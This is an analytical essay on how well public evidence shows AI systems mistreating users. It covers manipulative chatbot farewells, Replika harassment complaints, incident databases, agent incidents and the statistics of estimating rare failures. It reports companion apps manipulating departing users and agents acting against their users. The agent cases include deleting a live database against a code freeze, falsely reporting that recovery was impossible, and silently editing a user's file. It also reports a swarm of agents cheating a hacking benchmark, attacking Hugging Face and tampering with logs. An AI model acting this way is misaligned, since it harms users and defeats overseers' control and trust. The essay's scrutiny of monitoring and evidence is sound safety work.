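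The chatbots gave manipulative replies to 59 per cent of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The average for these five was 37.4 per cent. The researchers found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked to a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes. In a later experiment, which used a plainer neutral reply, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

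| Reply to the farewell | Approximate share of replies in five apps | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell | 6% | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 5% | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 7% | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
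| Says the user is leaving too soon | 13% | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 8% | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times. The ratio is large because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. Even the most effective reply added only a little over three messages and about 80 seconds.

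Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising "one more thing", while the other replies often made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of the participants whose further messages the researchers examined, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

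The most effective reply, the "one more thing" message, also provoked the least backlash. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were not noticeably keener to quit the app or warn others about it. Tracking complaints and cancellations would therefore tend to detect crude manipulation but miss the most effective kind.

The 37.4 per cent figure is the share of farewells that drew a manipulative reply, and most conversations don't contain a farewell. In three other sets of chatbot data, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in about 12 to 23 per cent of conversations. If the five apps had similar rates, between 4 and 9 per cent of their conversations would contain such a reply. The figure is also an average that gives each app equal weight, although some have far more users than others.

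The definition of manipulation is broad too. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without meaning harm. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some may have been designed to be possessive. Someone who picks a jealous vampire for a romantic story might enjoy the vampire grabbing their arm. The audit can't distinguish these cases from an app exploiting a lonely person who wants to go to bed.

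### Sexual harassment complaints about Replika

Some Replika users have complained in app-store reviews that the chatbot sexually harassed them. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the American Google Play Store, from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and long reviews, then used software to select the 35,105 with negative sentiment. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human reviewers rejected 240 flags, leaving 800 complaints.

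Many complaints gave few details, but 177 described persistent sexual behaviour, often after the user had objected. Another 106 concerned unwanted photos or requests for them, and 85 said that safety features had failed. One user chose a "brother" relationship to avoid flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors.

The 800 complaints are about 0.5 per cent of the original reviews, but this is not the share of users whom Replika harassed. Most users never write a review, and the researchers did not check all the reviews that GPT-3.5 had rejected. They also could not see the conversations, so they relied on users' accounts of whether an advance was unsolicited.

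Some complaints suggest that the company's business aims contributed. In 93 reviews, users described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. Several said the chatbot had sent blurred sexual pictures and the app had then asked them to pay to see more. A language model can produce flirtatious messages without any commercial aim behind them, but the company decides which pictures the app can send and what it charges for.

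Changes in the complaints over time support the same conclusion. Complaints rose around September 2022, when the company let Replika's avatars send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. The share of reviews alleging harassment peaked at 2.97 per cent around December, when male avatars gained the same feature, just before the press began covering the problem. (Namvarpour and colleagues date the peak to December 2023, but their data end before then and their timeline puts it in 2022.) Complaints fell substantially after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023.

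This is good evidence that product decisions affected how much the model harassed users, or at least how often users complained about it, but it doesn't explain every case. The model may have been bad at following settings and recognising refusals. The company had also fine-tuned it on user feedback, so approval from people who wanted a sexual companion could have made it more sexual with people who didn't.

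### Whether the aim belongs to the company

The goodbye audit provides less evidence about causes. The absence of manipulative replies from Flourish fits the theory that business aims matter, because Flourish operates as a public benefit corporation and was the only app that sold no premium features. But Flourish is only one app, and it also differs from the others in subject and design. Among the other five, PolyBuzz and Talkie show advertisements and had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai also shows advertisements and had the lowest rate.

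De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulation came from developers' instructions, optimising the models or side effects of fine-tuning. A company could tell a chatbot to discourage people from leaving. It could also train the chatbot on whatever keeps people talking, and get the same behaviour without asking for it. Or the model could have learned clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need to see the apps' instructions and training data, or run the same model with and without the company's instructions.

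These apps are strong evidence against the modest claim that models don't mistreat the people they work for. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that models have no agenda of their own, because a chatbot that manipulates users to increase a company's revenue may be serving the company's agenda.

### What published cases and incident databases can show

An authentic transcript of a hostile reply proves that the model can produce one, at least under the conditions of that conversation. A single threatening reply refutes a claim that the model never threatens its users. But we can't estimate from it how common threats are, because we don't know how many similar replies went unpublished or how many conversations went well.

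The Star said that tens of millions of people used Yuanbao each day and that there had been no earlier reports of insults. But TechNode reported that multiple users had shared screenshots and recordings of abuse. If some of them came forward only because the first complaint attracted attention, the earlier lack of reports was poor evidence that no abuse had occurred.

Incident databases collect such cases, largely from news coverage. In the AI Incident Database, people submit reports, and editors group those about the same event into an incident. The January Yuanbao case is Incident 1382, and its only listed report is Report 6883, Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). If the numbering has no large gaps, the database has about five reports per incident, so some events must have received much more coverage than this one.

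The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more heavily on automation. Its entry for the January case, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), contains an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the case counts as an incident. The summary presents as fact the user's claim that they had not provoked the chatbot, which Tencent's statement supported. The New Year picture has a separate entry, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026).

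The totals in these databases depend on press attention as well as harm. A case usually appears only if a user notices the problem and publishes it, and a journalist then finds it interesting. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company, a shocking screenshot or the first case of its kind than an ordinary insult. If they became twice as likely to report hostile replies, the number of recorded incidents could double without any change in the models' behavior.

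Incident counts also don't reflect the size of each incident. Gemini's one message to one student could count as one incident, and so could 16 hours of abuse from Grok. The 800 complaints about Replika could count as one incident or hundreds, depending on how editors grouped them. The databases are useful for finding examples and comparing companies' explanations, but their totals don't measure how often models fail.

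OpenAI's harassment rate covers abuse aimed at anyone, so it doesn't measure hostility to users either. OpenAI could produce a more useful figure by having its grader record whom the abuse targeted and whether the user had requested it.

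## Agents that exceed their instructions or pursue their own goals

A chatbot can upset someone with abusive text, but an agent can also delete their photographs, because it acts through tool calls. Each tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. A wrong call may take effect before the user has seen it, and it may also affect people who never chose to use the agent.

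One task can contain hundreds of these actions. Suppose an agent does something its user would forbid once in every 1,000 tool calls. In a task with 200 calls, the chance of at least one such action is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

A tiny rate of forbidden actions per call can therefore lead to at least one in nearly a fifth of tasks. But forbidden actions probably cluster in certain tasks, as failures do in long chats, so they would affect fewer tasks, but more severely.

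### How much freedom agents have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from products that other companies and developers build on Claude. Claude judged the circumstances of each call. About 80 per cent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

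These figures suggest that agents could do only limited damage at the time, but Anthropic did not count how often they did something their users hadn't wanted. The 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 actions, most of which users had presumably requested. Claude also judged each call separately, so it would miss a harmful series of steps that each looked acceptable. Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data to check its judgements, and they suspect that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from tests.

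People were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. This approach works if the user notices the problem in time, which gets harder as agents work for longer. Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes.

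### The deletion of a Replit customer's database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The project was under a code freeze, which should have prevented any change to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, according to Fortune (2025), wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried, and got the data back. (A press account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.)

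When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission, panicked when its queries returned no results, and disobeyed an instruction to wait for human approval. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also rated the disaster 95 out of 100 when prompted to score itself.

The agent's confession is useful on the points Lemkin could check, namely that the database was gone and the freeze was in force. Like the chatbot confessions in complaints to the FTC, it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The false statement about the rollback is also hard to interpret, because Fortune leaves open whether the agent invented it or didn't know what recovery options it had. The statement made the damage look worse, so it would be an odd lie for an agent trying to protect itself.

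Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases should help whatever caused the deletion, because it limits what an agent that ignores instructions can reach.

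The agent broke an explicit instruction from its user, Lemkin, and misinformed him about the consequences. This is a counterexample to the claim that models never mistreat the people they work for. But the published accounts give no indication that the agent deleted the database to pursue a goal of its own.

### Collecting cases from social media

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has made the most systematic attempt to collect cases like Lemkin's. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for posts in which users showed what an AI system had done. They defined scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and worked in four stages:

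1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which an innocent explanation was less plausible than one related to scheming. 895 posts scored at least 5.
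4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and excluded experiments, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related", a term that also covers cases involving only misalignment or only concealment. An agent that openly ignores an order can therefore count. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

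It is hard to know how many of the 698 cases are real. On 52 test posts, Opus agreed with the human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to rule out that Opus wrongly passed 0.4 per cent of all 183,420 posts, which would account for about 730 of the 895 it passed. The researchers tried to reduce such errors by telling Opus to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary mistake rather than scheming.

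Many of the incidents resemble Lemkin's. One user's agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, misread an instruction to clear a cache and erased a whole drive, including years of photographs. Claude Code destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain the most harmful cases better than scheming does.

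The only incident with a score of 8 harmed someone who wasn't using the agent. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. After the project rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing one of the maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post.

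Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. The centre now runs the project continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 so far that year, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Most incidents caused no major harm, but the share in the more serious categories was rising, according to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

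The increase may reflect worse behaviour, but several popular agents also came out during the original study, and people may have become keener to report problems. Eastern Eye (2026) notes that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Their work gives agents plenty of chances to delete things, and they are unusually likely to recognise a problem and post about it. Bordoloi, in an opinion piece for the website Sify, complains that the original study relies more on alarming language than on its data. The criticism is fair if people read the total as a measure of how often agents scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves say estimating this would require knowing how many times a model could have schemed but didn't.

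The observatory also records cases in which an agent went too far in serving its user. In August 2026, according to Arab48, an agent in Australia removed someone else from the waiting list for a morning gym class to make room for its user, without the user's knowledge. The agent apologised but could not put that person back on the list.

### The incidents of summer 2026

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that five months of monitoring tens of millions of internal coding sessions had produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. More serious incidents came to light that summer:

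| Incident | Where it arose | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use, including an internal evaluation | A public programming contest; OpenAI reported no harm to customers |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI test of hacking ability | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | Company tests | Three outside organisations |
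| Unauthorised actions in a British government test | Test with internet access | Real people whom the agents contacted |

None of these incidents happened in a public product, so a search of customers' conversations would not have found them. According to Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Meta also announced that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to servers through a third party's service.

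*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so, breaking out of its restricted environment in the process. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records credit it.

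On another occasion, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem it was supposed to solve. It told the user that it was getting around a security check. This was a serious breach, but the model was probably not trying to deceive the user, since it disclosed what it was doing.

OpenAI paused access to the model and looked for causes. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. It also began monitoring whole series of actions. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks. The improvement suggests that the model broke some instructions because it had lost track of them, although OpenAI made several changes at once and did not separate their effects.

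### What investigators found at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The source turned out to be a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

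Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

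Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. They then spent days trying to get the test's scoring software to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. Newport says the attack was an attempt to get stored answers, but noze reports that the investigators concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better result on the test.

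The evidence about motive has gaps. The investigators had to rely largely on what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators say that, apart from exceptions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation lasted six days, which was too short to settle much about whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR itself thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and according to The Decoder, it wants investigators to answer both questions.

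One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

The British test, run by the government's AI Security Institute, is harder to interpret. Scientific American reports 17 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents contacted real people with malicious files and left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to test their capabilities, and some of its prompts were faulty. These conditions explain part of the behaviour, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so obstacles can't be the whole explanation.

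### Whether the agents had goals of their own

In most of these cases, the agent's apparent aim came from its assignment. The matplotlib agent was trying to get its code accepted, the Australian agent was trying to get its user a gym place, and OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test. The aim changed with the task, much as Claude's false confirmations changed with the user, which favours the view that the agents were pursuing assigned work too aggressively.

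That description is too generous to the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking problems, presumably to measure their hacking ability, and a high score won by cheating would not measure that. The agents were therefore pursuing the score at the expense of its purpose, a goal that nobody had deliberately given them. Training may well have produced that goal, but a goal can come from training and still conflict with what the developer wants.

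The attack was arguably scheming under the definition that Shaffer Shane and colleagues use, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not share, on a message board it hadn't authorised, and tried to tamper with logs. The AI company employee known as Sam had listed scheming among the things that current models don't do, and that claim probably has at least one exception. Sam also claimed that models don't try to steer the world beyond the task in front of them. The attack is weaker evidence against that claim because, as far as the investigators could tell, the agents attacked an outside company to pass the test.

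Two details fit this account less well. When OpenAI replayed some of the long-running model's old sessions with the new safeguards, the model tried in one of them to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. It failed, and OpenAI rated the incident low in severity. In the British test, agents left behind materials that could have helped later agents. This looks like planning beyond a single task, although the published description doesn't establish that the agents intended it.

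Two of the user reports collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues also suggest independent preferences. In one, Claude removed adult content from a user's configuration file without saying so. In the other, an agent recommended a system design that would keep it in charge, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user challenged it. The admission is weak evidence, for the same reason as the Replit agent's talk of panic. The edited file is more interesting because the user had a direct reason to object and no assigned task seems to explain the change. But Anthropic trains Claude to be cautious about some sexual material, so Claude may have been misapplying its developer's preferences, and a single post on X isn't enough evidence to tell.

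Developers could get better evidence on whether agents have independent goals by varying the incentive. They could give agents the same task with and without a score, or tell them partway through that they had already passed, and see whether the unauthorised activity stopped. If it continued, and took a similar form in unrelated tasks, the case for an independent goal would be much stronger. Public incidents can't provide this comparison, because people report them only after something has gone wrong and the companies hold most of the logs. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

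What companies should do next depends on the cause. If agents mostly forget instructions or chase scores, better memory and better scoring should reduce the problem at its source, and OpenAI's experience offers some evidence that better memory helps. If a model had an aim of its own, restricting its access, as Replit did, would limit the damage but leave the aim in place.

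## What a sample can say about very rare failures

Attacks like the one on Hugging Face may be so rare that a company could check a million ordinary sessions and find none. Finding none would still make high failure rates implausible. How low a rate the sample can rule out depends on its size, the quality of the search, and whether failures happen independently.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of replies, and we examine n independent replies. The chance that none of them contains the failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably plausible, we set this chance at 5 per cent:

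(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

When a sample of n contains no cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would contain no cases less than 5 per cent of the time. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with stressing that seeing no cases does not justify concluding there is no risk.

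Most safety tests are too small to reveal much about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 73 per cent chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The largest test it reviews has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score would put an upper bound of about one in 700 on the failure rate.

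OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 traffic was much larger, with about 700,000 conversations and one graded reply from each. If a perfect search of those replies found no cases of a particular failure, the upper bound on its rate would be 3/700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000 replies.

Real searches miss cases. If the search has recall r, we can expect to find a case in a share r × p of replies, and the bound becomes

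p ≈ 3 / (r × n)

With 50 per cent recall, the bound doubles to 0.86 per 100,000. With 10 per cent recall, it is 4.3 per 100,000. If the search cannot recognise the failure at all, no sample is large enough to give a bound. (False positives are a separate problem, and people can remove them by checking whatever the search flags.)

### Why OpenAI's threshold was higher

When Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's conversations for new kinds of misalignment, they claimed to rule out only those that occurred in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. This limit is nearly seven times the one given by the rule of three, because they made two more cautious assumptions.

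They assumed that the search would reliably detect a new type of failure only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. An average of ten cases per sample is not enough, because about 46 per cent of samples would contain fewer than ten by chance.

They also allowed for as many as ten new types. They wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of missing any of them, so they allowed a 0.5 per cent chance for each. Together, these requirements mean that a failure must be common enough to produce about 20 cases in an average sample, and 20/700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000. Most of the increase comes from requiring ten occurrences:

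| Occurrences needed | New types allowed for | Average cases needed in the sample | Threshold per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The limit of ten types matters little. Allowing for 100 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

The calculation depends much more on the assumption that the search catches every type that occurs ten times. Williams and colleagues state this assumption, but their only evidence for it comes from calculator hacking, which was far more common. Even at GPT-5.4's lower rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 246 cases, and finding a behaviour with hundreds of examples doesn't show that the search would find one with ten.

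Ten examples of a failure give a search ten chances to detect it, but those chances may not be independent. If they were, and the search had a 30 per cent chance of detecting each example, it would miss all ten only about 3 per cent of the time. Examples of the same failure resemble one another, however, so whatever makes one hard to detect may affect them all. For instance, if the model misreports documents that aren't in the transcript, the tenth case will be as hard to spot as the first. A search that misses a fifth of the types of failure for this reason will keep missing them however many conversations it covers.

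OpenAI could test the assumption by inventing 60 new types of failure, hiding ten examples of each among real conversations, and counting how many types the search finds. If it found all 60, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5 per cent on the share of such types it misses. The planted failures would have to be as subtle as real ones, which is hard to arrange for failures that nobody has seen yet.

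### Rare failures at ChatGPT's scale

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance that a sample of a million conversations contains no case is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = 90%

A billion conversations would contain about 100 cases. ChatGPT would reach a billion conversations in six days if each of its 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week.

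| Failure rate | Cases a week in 1.2 billion conversations | Chance that a sample of a million has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 | 99.9% |

How much these rates matter depends on how bad the failure is. GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation in 17.6 of every 100,000 replies, which would be about 211,000 times a week if each user got one reply a week. Each case wastes a few seconds. If ChatGPT persuaded someone to stop taking essential medicine once in ten million conversations, that would happen to 120 people a week, and almost anyone would consider it the more urgent problem. Yet a sample of 700,000 would contain about 123 needless questions and probably none of the dangerous conversations.

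For some failures, even one case would be too many. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that a model may handle far more inputs after release than it did in training, so developers cannot rely on training to make these failures rare enough.

Observation cannot provide the necessary assurance either. Suppose a company expects M conversations in the next year and wants the chance of even one catastrophe to be below 1 per cent. The rate per conversation must then be below about 0.01/M. To establish this with the rule of three, the company would need

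n = 3 / (0.01/M) = 300 × M

clean conversations. It would have to watch 300 years of equally heavy use without a single case before it could vouch for the next year.

Records of ordinary use are therefore much better evidence about common mistreatment than about catastrophes. Researchers can use them to find that a model misreports its work in one reply out of 400, but not to rule out that it will someday do something disastrous.

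### Failures that arrive together

The rule of three assumes that the replies in the sample are independent. Replies to the same person may not be. If each user contributes m replies, and ρ is the correlation between failures in one user's replies, a sample of n replies is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 700,000 replies came from 70,000 people, ten each. If failures depended entirely on who the user was, ρ would be 1 and the sample would be worth only 70,000 replies. The upper bound would rise from 0.43 to 4.3 per 100,000.

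Failures that depend on the date cause a bigger problem. A fault might affect 1 per cent of replies on one day of the year, perhaps because of a tax deadline. Its average rate over the year would be 2.7 per 100,000, close to OpenAI's threshold, but a service that writes 1.2 billion replies a week would produce about 1.7 million failures on that day. OpenAI took its GPT-5.4 sample from a single fortnight in March 2026, which would have about a 4 per cent chance of including that day. Sampling more conversations from the same fortnight would not raise that chance, but if the same 700,000 were spread evenly across the year, about 1,900 would fall on the bad day and about 19 of those would contain the fault.

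Even a year of conversations can't reveal failures whose cause does not exist yet. For example, logs from before an agent could send email can't contain cases of it emailing the wrong person. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, world events and seasonal changes can make future conversations differ from past ones. They also warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

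Some of the worst episodes came in clusters, such as Grok's abuse on X and the coordinated attack on Hugging Face. A count of agent sessions made a week before the attack could have shown very few failures.

Clustering can also make failures easier to study once researchers know where the clusters are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that models' errors follow systematic patterns and uses those patterns to estimate error rates of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent on standard tests, with a standard error of about 1 per cent of the estimate.

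Companies could use the same idea on their logs. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million conversations, but only when users ask an agent to delete files, which they do in one conversation out of 1,000. Among those conversations, the rate is one in 10,000. A sample of a million of them would contain about 100 failures, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the rate for all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest such sampling as a future improvement. It will underestimate the rate if some failures occur in kinds of conversations that nobody thought to sample.

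### Making rare failures more common in the sample

Researchers have begun to adapt methods from other fields that deal with rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft, and describes such work on language models as still at an early stage.

One approach is importance sampling, in which researchers deliberately make the failure more frequent and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to a model's replies to a single prompt. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which makes harmful replies more likely. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by

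(probability under the real model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

If the real model would write a particular harmful reply once in a million attempts and the unsafe version writes it once in 100, each appearance gets a weight of 1/10,000. The average weight over all the replies, counting harmless ones as zero, estimates the real model's failure rate.

The researchers tested this on five small open models, using the 313 StrongREJECT requests. They first sent each request 10,000 times to measure how often the models failed. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer on a single standard attempt, but 74 per cent got at least one in 10,000 attempts. Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from repeated asking with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

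These requests mostly test whether a model is too compliant. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered people or invented facts, which is closer to acting against users. Importance sampling did at least as well as ordinary sampling, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare. However, they used only 20 prompts for each behaviour, and they chose leading prompts because typical ones would have produced too few failures to check the method.

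The chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a question is worded. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. When another model reworded the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance for one version was 19 per cent. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

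The method also needs a grader that can recognise the failure and access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. The unsafe version must fail in the same ways as the real model. If it readily produces insults but almost never the subtle lies that appear in the real model's output, the estimate will usually be too low.

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, studied the complementary problem of rare inputs. They tested methods for estimating how often random text would lead each of three very small language models to produce a particular next token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rates, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

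Importance sampling again worked best. It searches for inputs that make the chosen token more likely, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. It fails when the trigger is too hard to find, so Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the rate without finding any examples. They split the model's internal state on each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which would produce the rare token.

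The second method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, but the procedure ensures only that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that this difference can bias the estimates. Wu and Hilton hope such methods could eventually help with a model that deliberately behaves well until it sees signs of real use. Their experiments were much simpler than that case, with random strings of tokens and single-token outputs, whereas a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens and many actions.

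### Extrapolating from near misses

A prompt can be dangerous even if the model answers it safely the first time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with a given behaviour. They use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

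Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent have at least 10^−4. Making the group ten times more select has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last prompt would produce the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time, although no prompt in the test came close. In practice, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, where a prompt with elicitation probability p has the score

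−log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

They tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

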